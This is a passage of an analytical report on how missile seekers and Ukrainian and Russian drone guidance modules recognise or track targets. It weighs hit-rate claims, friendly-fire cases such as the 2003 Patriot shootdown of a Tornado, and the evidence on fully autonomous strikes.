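The Tomahawk's scene matcher, the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), corrects the missile's position on the way to coordinates that planners chose before launch, and doesn't look for a target. Carr and Sobek (1980), in *Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC)*, called this an "autonomous" guidance concept, but only the navigation is autonomous.

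Its stored black-and-white map comes from a reconnaissance picture that may be months old, so the designers tried to discard whatever varies with the light. Irani and Christ explain that the processor subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and keeps only the sign of the result. Suppose a road crosses dark fields, and five neighbouring pixels have brightnesses of 40, 42, 80, 41 and 38. Their average is 48.2, so the road becomes white and the fields black. A dull sky that halves every brightness leaves the pattern unchanged. But if a shadow lowers the road's pixel from 80 to 30, the average drops to 38.2. The road then turns black, three of the four field pixels turn white, and only one pixel in five still matches the map.

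Matching on one pixel in five is worse than chance, because unrelated images match on half. Test flights showed a similar effect. The forecasting software gave every pixel at least a 50% chance of matching the map, but engineers found parts of a test scene where pixels matched less often, and some where they never matched. Reversing the pattern lowers agreement more than scrambling it does. If 80% of a scene is stable and matches the map on 85% of its pixels, and the other 20% has become random, total agreement is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 78%. If that 20% has completely reversed, total agreement is 68%.

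Planners tried to foresee such changes. They measured how much of a scene consisted of shadows that would move during the day or vanish at night, and then set the periods when the map would be reliable. At planned intervals they compared a new reconnaissance picture with the old one and made a new map if too much had changed, for example because trees had lost their leaves. For one scene, their forecasting software predicted that errors in the picture's geometry, such as scale and rotation, would reduce the match by an average of 2% of perfect agreement, but the measured reduction was 8%. The software also seemed to overstate the loss from noise, which partly hid the underestimate.

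A later version of the matcher, Block IIA, adds up the scores from successive frames after allowing for the missile's motion. For example, the true position might score 58% in each of four frames, while a different false position scores 62% in each frame and 50% in the other three. The true position does not have the highest score in any frame, but it averages 58% over all four, compared with 53% for each false position.

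Engineers could study these errors because they recorded the full grey-scale video on captive test flights, in which the equipment flies without being launched. The missile doesn't record that video. After a miss in combat, investigators would have the stored map and the forecast but not the camera's pictures, so they couldn't replay the match, and being able to read the template would be of limited use.

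A changed scene is still unlikely to make a Tomahawk attack the wrong type of object. If the earlier version of DSMAC finds no consistent position, it supplies no correction, and the missile keeps its accumulated inertial navigation errors. The missile would then probably miss, but land near the planned target.

### Brimstone and the search box

Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, has to recognise a type of target. According to public descriptions, its processor compares the echo from a millimetre-wave radar with stored characteristics of armoured vehicles and rejects objects such as cars and buildings. The crew can program the seeker to start searching only after the missile has passed over friendly troops, and can set an area outside which it accepts no target. If the missile finds no suitable target, it destroys itself. The maker, MBDA, has not published the exact criteria for recognising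 a target.

The box limits the harm a poor classifier can do. The hypothetical classifier that reported 20 buses as tanks on a busy road would make no such errors in a box of empty desert.

Over Libya in 2011, British aircraft mostly fired a newer version of the Brimstone missile that adds a laser sensor, and a crew member marked the chosen vehicle with a laser, so those attacks reveal little about automatic recognition. An attack that September is more relevant. According to British accounts of the time, two Tornado aircraft fired about two dozen of the older, radar-only missiles at a group of armoured vehicles near the desert town of Sebha and destroyed seven or eight. The crews had selected the group, so US policy would class a weapon used this way as semi-autonomous.

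Even this apparently clear result leaves the hit rate uncertain. Suppose there were eight vehicles, 24 missiles, and each missile that worked picked a vehicle at random. If all 24 hit something, the expected number of vehicles struck at least once is

8 × [1 − (7/8)²⁴] = 7.7

If only 16 weapons hit, the expected number of wrecks is 7.1, so a count of seven or eight fits a hit rate of two-thirds about as well as a perfect one. The count also gives no evidence of how the seekers would have responded to a bus, unless one was in the search area.

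### Harpy and the signals it accepts

The Israeli Harpy drone searches for radar transmissions, which are even more distinctive than armour. Its processor compares the signals it receives with a stored list. Radars differ in frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. A hypothetical rule might accept frequencies of 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz with 300 to 400 pulses per second. It would reject a ship's navigation radar at 9.4 gigahertz because of its frequency, and trees, trucks and houses because they transmit nothing.

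*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 study by Boulanin and Verbruggen for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, identified loitering weapons as the only offensive type known to find and attack targets autonomously. People set the area, the time and the category of target before launch. Harpy's category is unusually narrow, since it targets radars whose signals match a list, but a match doesn't establish who owns the radar or what stands beside it. Both sides may have bought the same model, or an army may have put the radar on the roof of a hospital.

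A mistake of this kind happened in Iraq in 2003 without an autonomous weapon. The crew of a US aircraft fired on an American Patriot air-defence battery that they believed was an enemy missile system, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary. A signal list can't prevent such an attack if friendly and enemy radars share the listed characteristics, or if the list is wrong.

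There is little public evidence of how Harpy has performed in combat. There is much more footage of its successor, Harop, which Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces. But Harop also has a camera through which an operator can choose the target, so its successes can't be credited to Harpy's rules. After a wrong attack by Harpy, engineers could check the stored list, but they would also need a recording of the signals in the area, because the drone destroys itself when it strikes.

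### The Exocets that hit Atlantic Conveyor

Radar-guided anti-ship missiles have traditionally searched for a large echo against a fairly uniform background. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft attacked the British carrier group with Exocet missiles. The group included the carriers Hermes and Invincible, as well as Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship Britain had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores.

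The defence minister Peter Blaker gave the government's account to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1983). He said that the ships had fired chaff, a cloud of reflecting strips that produces a false radar echo, and that the missiles found no warship and locked on to Atlantic Conveyor "at the edge of their search area". A member of Parliament had asked how the missiles were "deflected" from Hermes, but Blaker didn't use that word.

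Think Defence, a military blog, reports that the missiles flew through the chaff and then detected Atlantic Conveyor, and that 12 of the 149 people on board died. It quotes the official Board of Inquiry, which found that two Exocets hit the rear of the ship on the port side while she was turning. Some other accounts mention one hit. According to *Atlantic Conveyor*, a private website about the ship, the plan was to point her stern at incoming missiles to present the smallest possible radar image.

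If the Argentine crews wanted a carrier, the seeker's rule of accepting large echoes was probably too broad. Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship of nearly 15,000 tonnes, also returned a large echo, and the seeker would have accepted a neutral container ship in the same position. This error is easy to miss in a list of ships sunk, because Atlantic Conveyor was carrying helicopters, ammunition and equipment for the landings, and her loss seriously harmed the British campaign.

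Investigators could reconstruct the missiles' flight much better than their seekers' processing. The frigate HMS Brilliant tracked both missiles until they struck, and a declassified memo to the cabinet includes a chart of their paths. Neither the tracking nor the chart shows which echoes the seekers compared or why they rejected one. The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict* lists the Board's submission as open to visitors at Kew, but the archive keeps at least one file of witness statements closed to outside researchers.

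### Chaff, flares and decoys

If Blaker's account is right, the chaff of 25 May worked in that no missile hit a warship, but its false echoes didn't hold the missiles for long. According to a diary from HMS Brilliant, reproduced by Think Defence, the chaff "worked for a second" before the missiles locked on again. After an earlier Exocet attack struck the destroyer HMS Sheffield, naval staff reviewed the options in a British Ministry of Defence minute, *Countermeasures to Exocet*. The archive's summary lists chaff and jamming by helicopter, describes weapons that shoot missiles down as ineffective, and stresses the need for early warning.

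Chaff is older than guided missiles. British bombers dropped metal strips over Hamburg in 1943 to fill German radar screens with false echoes. A thin strip reflects most strongly when its length is about half the radar's wavelength, so a light bundle can look as large as an aircraft on radar. Against a homing missile, chaff is meant to give the seeker another object that satisfies its rule.

Flares can deceive simple heat seekers, which steer towards the strongest source in view, because a flare can burn more brightly than an engine. Engineers responded by adding rules. Some seekers compare brightness in two infrared bands, because flares and engines emit different proportions of each. Others track how a source moves, since a flare slows down quickly after release. On the ground, an army can deceive a person or a camera with an inflatable tank, add a heater to deceive thermal sensors, and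 imitate a radar with a cheap transmitter.

A simple written rule helps investigators, but it also helps the enemy, because anyone who knows that a missile follows heat can think of using a flare. Designers can easily test a rule against the decoys they have imagined, but each exception they add may reject real targets. For example, a seeker that ignores any heat source that slows suddenly may lose an aircraft that brakes hard.

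### A Tornado that fitted the rule for a missile

The best-documented error of a written rule happened in Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system whose radar and computer track and classify objects in the sky and recommend or launch interceptors. Patriot isn't a missile seeker, so the comparison applies to its rules, not to steering. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members.

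The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmitters and therefore threatens the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe signal. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards its base. The British board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

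The second half of the rule failed because the Tornado's encrypted friend-or-foe equipment didn't answer, most likely due to a power fault that the cockpit didn't display. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

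The board could trace the error because it had the criteria, the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, and witnesses on both sides. Even so, it listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and the battery's poor communications. The US military's investigation found that a failure in the aircraft's transponder had led Patriot to misidentify it, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news report. Both investigations examined a rule that people could read, and they agreed on the events but stressed different causes.

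A second Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's task force examined both losses and the attack on the Patriot battery, and found that the data were often not enough to establish the exact causes. Even when investigators can read a weapon's rule, they need records of what the sensors received and what the crew saw.

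A series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying objects, according to Hawley's US Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Software upgrades didn't fully correct the problem, and the warnings didn't reach operators' training. The Army could inspect Patriot's rules and knew they could fail, but it still sent the system to war, partly because Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had strengthened its trust.

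### How often did it fail?

The 2003 Patriot campaign is one of the few cases with published totals, and its failure rate depends on the denominator. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were friendly fire. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amounted to about 0.005% of sorties.

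Both rates are correct, but the first describes what happened when Patriot fired and the second gives the risk to a friendly flight. They can differ so much because, according to the task force, about 60 Patriot units were operating amid more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so the units may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If a rule makes a fatal mistake once in a million observations, two million observations produce two losses on average. A test with a few hundred aircraft would almost certainly miss the fault.

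For most weapons, outsiders don't have even these totals. The Week's *France and the Falklands War missile* says Exocets hit three British ships in 1982, but calculating a success rate also requires the number fired. Histories of the war usually say aircraft launched five. One hit HMS Sheffield and one or two hit Atlantic Conveyor, so the success rate for air-launched missiles was 40% or 60%, or 20% if only hits on warships count. A launcher on land fired the missile that hit the third ship, HMS Glamorgan. The US Navy launched 288 Tomahawks in the 1991 Gulf War, but that total doesn't show how well the scene matcher worked. A missile can miss because of an engine fault or gunfire, or hit after a failed match if its inertial navigation was accurate enough.

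An absence of reported mistakes also needs a number beside it. If a weapon has made no wrong attack in n independent firings, the highest error rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 12% for 24 firings and 1% for 300. The formula assumes that somebody would have noticed and reported a wrong attack, which isn't always likely behind enemy lines. It also applies only to future firings under the same conditions.

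### Favourable conditions

Those conditions were often easy. The weapons with good reputations worked where people had already made the task much easier, as the following table shows.

| Weapon | What people fixed before launch | Distinction the weapon was largely spared |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk with DSMAC | The target's position, the scenes along the route and the periods when their maps were reliable | One type of target from another |
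| Brimstone at Sebha | A group of armoured vehicles in open desert | Tanks from dense civilian traffic |
| Harpy | The area, the time and the types of radar | Radars from silent vehicles and buildings |
| Exocet | A patch of open sea | Ships from land clutter |

In the Exocet attack, the benefit disappeared as soon as one extra object, a large merchant ship, entered the search area. Boulanin and Verbruggen likewise say that the performance of automatic target recognition in general deteriorates rapidly as surroundings become more cluttered and the weather gets worse.

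Combat records are a poor way to compare older seekers with learned ones, because commanders may use the newer weapon in harder places. Suppose a template-matching missile hits the right target in 90% of desert attacks and 40% of attacks in towns, while a missile with a learned classifier manages 95% and 60%. If crews fire 90 of the older missiles in the desert and 10 in towns, 85 out of 100 succeed. If they fire 20 of the newer ones in the desert and 80 in towns, only 67 succeed, even though the newer missile is better in both settings.

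## Guidance modules on Ukrainian and Russian attack drones

A few large companies build missiles such as Brimstone, and air forces fire them in small numbers. In Ukraine, small firms sell guidance modules the size of a bar of soap, which soldiers bolt to drones that cost a few hundred dollars. Makers and officials call nearly all of these modules artificial intelligence, but some recognise types of target while others only follow whatever the pilot has pointed at. Reports of hits seldom show which of the two happened.

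Most of these attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The end of the flight is the hardest part, because jammers protect valuable vehicles, and hills or buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends. Operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10% to 15%, and that very skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. A guidance module takes over the steering at the end of the flight. The pilot typically selects the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work, according to a Ukrainian deputy minister who spoke to Janes and other media.

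### Following a patch or naming an object

A visual tracker needs no label for its target. The pilot puts a marker over a vehicle on the screen and flips a switch, and the drone then flies towards that patch of the image even if its link to the pilot fails.

In classification, a neural network labels the objects in an image. Designers can use these labels to help a tracker stay on a vehicle the pilot has chosen, to draw boxes on the screen for the pilot to choose from, or to let the drone choose the target.

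| Who picks the target | What the software has to do | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot marks it | Find the same patch in the next frame | The marker slides onto something nearby |
| The software proposes, the pilot confirms | Label objects from a fixed list | The pilot accepts a wrong label in a blurred picture |
| The software picks within an area | Label objects and reject everything else | The drone attacks an object of the wrong type |

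A tracker can be a plain template matcher. When the pilot flips the switch to lock on, the processor copies the pixels inside the marker as its template. In the next frame, it finds the position near the old one with the highest r and moves the marker there. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) similarly describes machine vision on Russian and Ukrainian drones as software that memorises an image of the target and locks on to it. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares it to the focus tracking on a good camera. A drone with such a module can be sold as "AI-guided" even if it has no learned target recognition.

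The tracker has to keep replacing its template, the copied picture of the target, because the target looks larger as the drone approaches. A vehicle that is 12 pixels long from 500 metres is 120 pixels long from 50 metres. Each replacement may be slightly off-centre. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 500 metres in about 17 seconds, or some 420 frames at 25 frames per second. If the template is replaced in every frame and each new one is off by a quarter of a pixel, to the left or right at random, the errors mostly cancel and the marker ends up about 5 pixels from where it should be. If every template is off in the same direction, for example because a wall keeps entering the edge of the marker, the errors add up to more than 100 pixels.

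A shadow that covers only part of a vehicle also weakens the match. Suppose the template is the row of pixels (1, 3, 1, 3). If a shadow cuts the whole vehicle's brightness to a quarter, r stays at +1 because the formula ignores overall brightness and contrast. If the shadow covers only the right half, the pixels become (1, 3, 0.25, 0.75) and r drops to 0.60. A tracker may therefore lose a vehicle at the edge of a tree line even though a person watching the video could easily follow it.

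A network trained to find a vehicle's outline can re-centre the marker on the vehicle in every frame. Some trackers are neural networks trained on video to find any given object again without identifying what it is. A drone with deep learning on board therefore doesn't necessarily recognise tanks.

### The TFL-1 module

The best-documented module is TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. When the company demonstrated it to CSIS, a pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's boundaries. The company was still testing separate software that would find targets by itself.

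Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, summarises a Le Monde report that describes the module's three modes: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting, and blue for an "enhanced neural-network mode" used against armoured targets. The names suggest that only the blue mode depends on recognising a type of vehicle, but the descriptions are too short to confirm this. The module works over the last 400 to 500 metres.

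NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a more recent demonstration in a field outside Kyiv. The head of the test team said the onboard computer ran a deep-learning network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road and saw a red flash confirming the lock. When the pilot let go of the control stick, the drone flew itself to the car.

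NPR's reporter could confirm that the lock worked, but the test shows little about the network, because the pilot had already picked the car and a plain tracker might have followed it equally well. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that the main improvement in his software is that it can recognise a target as it passes through shadows or tree lines instead of locking on to a set of pixels. This gain is plausible, but measuring it would require running the module with and without its network on the same recorded flights, and the company has published no such comparison.

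### Claims about hits

Hit rates for TFL-1 come from people with a stake in them. A claim here is graded as the maker's if it comes from a company selling the product, a unit's if it comes from soldiers who use it, the enemy's if one side is describing the other's weapon, and independent if the source has no stake in the result. According to Defence Matters, no third party has verified the makers' figures, and the makers have published no data on false locks, recognition range or delay. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives more recent figures.

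| Claim about TFL-1 | Reported by | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four times as many hits, for about 10% more cost | Defence Matters | Maker's |
| Two to five times as many hits, for 10% to 20% more cost | Hindustan Times | Maker's |
| One brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% (preliminary) | Kyiv Independent | Maker's, about a unit |
| All of the first 10 test launches hit | Velhan | Unit's, second-hand |
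| About half of the first 20 strikes succeeded | Velhan | Unit's, second-hand |

A fourfold improvement, the top of the makers' range, would raise a 15% hit rate to 60%, but it can't apply to the very skilled pilots whom CSIS describes, because four times 30% is 120%. The last row comes from a pilot in the Nemesis brigade, which bought 100 modules. Hitting half the time was a great improvement if the brigade's pilots normally hit 10% to 15% of the time, but it may have been no improvement if they were already among the best. With only 20 strikes, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

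The success rate also depends on whether it is counted from launch or from lock-on. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 40 get close enough for the pilot to lock on. If 10 hit without a module and 32 hit with one, the success rate rises from 10% to 32% of all launches, or from 25% to 80% of the drones that got close enough. A maker can honestly quote the second pair of figures and a brigade commander the first. The reports on TFL-1 don't specify which count they use.

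Units have their own reason to report hits. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones* reports that soldiers who score hits with TFL-1 drones earn extra "e-points", each worth about $242 of equipment from a government marketplace. According to Defence Matters, the rules for verifying these hits are not public in detail.

Strong sales do not prove the advertised gain in hit rate either, because a small fraction of that gain would justify buying the module. CSIS and Velhan give the module's price as $50 to $100, and Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that it started at $150. A complete drone with the module cost $448 when the drone maker Vyriy introduced it. If the module added 10% to the price, the plain drone cost about $407, or about $2,040 per hit at a hit rate of 20%. Doubling the hit rate would lower the cost per hit to $1,120, but the buyer would break even at a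 hit rate of 22%.

### Other modules and what their cameras can show

VGI-9, which drone manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, is close to a pure tracker. The pilot confirms the target by eye and activates the lock, and the drone dives on the selected point. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim, for example towards the thinnest part of a tank's armour. The description includes no step in which software classifies the target.

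The maker of ZIR, another Ukrainian module, says its neural network was trained on open-source pictures and detects infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air-defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. The module is said to lock on from 1 kilometre away and hit targets moving at up to 64 km/h, with a precision of about 90 centimetres. The maker was also working on missions in which the drone would search a set zone by itself. These are all the maker's claims, and its account includes no confusion matrix or false-alarm rate. Because the network is meant to detect both civilian cars and tanks, the most important error rate is how often it mistakes one for the other.

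Reported ranges for onboard target recognition vary widely. CSIS puts the range at 1 kilometre on average in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras can't recognise targets at 500 metres. He called the technology "raw" and said that it worked only moderately well on front-line drones and had trouble with moving targets.

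Lenses may explain much of the disagreement. A 7-metre tank seen from the side at 500 metres covers about 0.8 degrees. A camera that spreads 640 pixels over 100 degrees shows it about 5 pixels long, below the 6 pixels that Licata's square target needed to stand out from noise. With a 40-degree lens, the same tank is 13 pixels long at 500 metres, 6 at 1 kilometre and 3 at 2 kilometres. Digital zoom adds no detail. A range of 2 kilometres therefore implies a much better or narrower-angle camera than a cheap drone usually carries, whatever network processes the picture.

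### The Lancet's lock-on faults

Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the automatic lock-on malfunctioned in late 2023 and early 2024. In combat footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed a Lancet attacking a camouflaged target. In February 2024, Western experts questioned how much of the attack was automatic and whether the drone could reliably recognise objects.

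This evidence is closer to independent than the makers' hit rates, because outside analysts could watch the recordings. But the recordings show only the Lancet's behavior, so they don't establish whether it used a learned classifier. A tracker whose template had drifted would have behaved the same way, as would a classifier that suddenly scored the debris higher than the vehicle. An operator's mistaken correction is also possible.

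One clip also doesn't establish a failure rate, and armies choose which clips to publish. The Institute for the Study of War sees a sign of wider trouble in both armies' increased effort, in 2024 and early 2025, on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control until impact, so these drones don't need a tracker to reach their target under jamming.

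### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with more than 100 small drones hidden in lorries parked nearby. The SBU said that pilots controlled the drones, and that when some lost the signal, they continued along a planned route with the help of AI and detonated when they reached their assigned target. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed.

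The aircraft were large, stood in known places and could not move in time, although the attack is often cited as a success for AI targeting. A drone that follows a stored route to a parked bomber does much the same thing as a Tomahawk missile. Satellite images are independent evidence of the damage, but only the attacker's statement describes how the drones found their targets, and it doesn't establish that any drone had to tell a bomber from something else.

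### V2U and the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia

Two Russian drones provide stronger evidence that some drones select targets onboard. One is the V2U, a loitering munition. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian intelligence, which says Russia has used the V2U since February 2025, took one apart and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside. The Jetson Orin is a small computer for running neural networks, with versions from $249. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U as identifying and selecting targets by itself.

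The Institute for the Study of War describes what may be the same drone without naming it. It had a Jetson computer, a laser rangefinder and a 3-kilogram warhead, and Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six. It reportedly navigated by comparing the ground with stored images, then detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. This description comes from a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert, so it is one side's claim about its enemy's weapon. The Jetson alone is weak evidence of autonomous targeting, since the same board can run a tracker or match terrain. Neither side has published how often the drones hit their intended targets.

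The Molniya is a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. In October 2025, the Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said that intercepted video showed one with automatic lock-on and guidance. Kohanets, in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*, quotes his view that Russia wanted the drone to hit distant targets after it lost its radio link near the ground. Beskrestnov is on the opposing side, though his claim rests on the drone's own video signal, and it describes tracking rather than target recognition. Because the drone transmits video, a pilot is probably watching.

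On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation for which reporters interviewed Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to these sources, operators sent the drone towards the station, where its software was to pick the final target, such as propane tanks. On the way, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below.

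The evidence comes in several pieces that support different conclusions:

| Evidence | What it supports | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | No pilot marked a target during the flight | Enemy's, with two wrecks shown to reporters |
| Each of the two wrecks contained a Jetson Orin | The drones could run a neural network | Independent, since Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs |
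| The computer held stored terrain pictures | The drone could find its way without satellites | Enemy's |
| Its code listed the kinds of object to attack | The drone could choose a target by type | Enemy's |

A drone can fly to a set point by matching terrain and explode there without recognising anything, so a missing antenna rules out a pilot but doesn't prove that the drone had a classifier. Only the code proves that, and Ukrainian specialists could read it because the computer was not encrypted. Meduza points out that the wreckage shown to reporters came from other drones, not from the one that killed the three people. That drone hit a wall first, so its crash can't show which object it had selected, or whether it had selected one at all.

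Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. She belongs to neither army, but she was judging evidence that Ukrainian investigators had gathered. Experts from other countries could settle the matter by examining the code. Until they do, the case is good but not independently confirmed evidence that the drone carried a learned classifier to choose its target.

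### Who decides to strike

Ukraine's official position in 2026, stated in the Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons*, is that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. The ministry reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, that more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones, and that it wants every front-line drone to have such technology. It describes terrain navigation, object recognition and lock-on as separate functions but doesn't say how many of the systems perform each one, so the figure of 70 can't serve as a count of weapons with learned classifiers.

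In September 2026, the ministry tested modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven did, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. If every module hit only half the time, each would have a 50% chance of passing, and the chance of six or more passing would be about 6%, so most of the modules were probably better than that. A module with an 80% hit rate would pass about nine times out of ten.

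The ministry's test is the closest thing to an independent test of the modules, although the ministry buys them and wants to promote them. It compares products under the same conditions and does not rely on the makers' own counts. But the published criteria mention only one vehicle, so a tracker that follows a pilot's marker and a classifier that finds the vehicle by itself would both score a hit. To distinguish them, the ministry would have had to put a bus on the same road and let the drone choose its target.

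RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* ("The drone finds and destroys the target itself") describes a lock and a hands-off attack, despite its headline, and adds that soldiers will decide on each mission whether to use the function. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the ministry repeated that a human decides to strike and said that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, and much of the rise may come from more modules at the front.

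Some of the ministry's other descriptions are harder to fit with the rule. In June 2026 it explained how its "middle strike" drones attack targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, operators fly the drone to a chosen grid square, where onboard software takes over and puts a tracking marker on a target once it recognises one. The account includes no step at which a person approves the marker. Either the ministry left that step out, or it counts the choice of the square as the human decision. Under the American definition, that choice would count only if the operator had chosen a specific group of targets in the square.

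Ukraine has also tested weapons that clearly go beyond the rule. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. This may refer to an episode near Chasiv Yar that became public in June 2026 and that Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats as unconfirmed. Fedorov's admission about his own side is stronger evidence than an accusation against the enemy would be, but he gave no numbers of launches, hits or mistakes.

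No public statement since September appears to have changed the official position. At the end of October, The Fourth Law's test chief told NPR that humans still select the target. Azhnyuk told the same reporter it was "not unthinkable" that drones would make their own decisions in some years. He argued that Ukraine could not refuse AI decisions if Russia used them. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

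Pilots already have a smaller role when the software proposes targets. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) quotes a speaker who is delighted that AI can put a box on a target a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it at all. If the pilot confirms the box without being able to check it, the pilot decides based on the classifier's label.

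### What the hits reveal about recognition

Nearly all the published hit rates are for modules that follow a target chosen by a pilot. They are evidence that automating the last 500 metres of flight helps, but they provide little evidence on whether deep learning does this better than template matching. Based on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, CSIS estimates that this technology raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Even if the estimate is right, it measures the benefit of not needing a radio link, which a fibre-optic cable also provides.

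The ministry says that its Avengers software, which uses learned recognition, detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in video from reconnaissance drones and takes 2.2 seconds per item. Developers can train networks on a related set of 5 million labelled battlefield frames. The 70% figure does not include a false-alarm rate. The software advises analysts instead of steering a weapon, so they can still watch the video if it fails.

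Claims about the drones' own recognition abilities include hardly any numbers. The ministry says middle-strike drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but gives no error rate. CSIS also says AI can see through decoys and camouflage, yet lists both among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk. She told the Kyiv Independent that software trained mostly on pictures from cheap analogue cameras can tell a tank or vehicle from a person "but not more than that". This is a much coarser distinction than telling apart the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, and a rule based on size and shape might handle much of it.

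Better evidence will be hard to get. A drone with a tracker and one with a classifier may have the same airframe, camera and computer, as Hindustan Times observes, and differ only in software that usually burns with the drone. The Zaporizhzhia investigators had intact wrecks and readable code. According to CSIS, Ukrainian makers encrypt their code so that Russia can't copy it. This would also keep an outside investigator from finding out whether a Ukrainian drone had followed its pilot's marker or picked the target itself, unless the maker handed over the key and the flight records.

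## Evidence on targeting people and working in cluttered places

Most guidance modules in Ukraine keep a drone aimed at whatever its pilot has marked, which can be a soldier on foot or a truck. A weapon that searched for people by itself would have a much harder task, because it would have to find someone who covers a few pixels, often among other people. Its user would also need good grounds to believe that this person was a lawful target.

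### Why people don't fit a stored signature

A few hundred stored views can cover much of the variation in a tank's appearance, because a tank consists of rigid metal parts built to one design. Warships have few moving parts large enough to change their outline, and a radar can be detected by its own signal.

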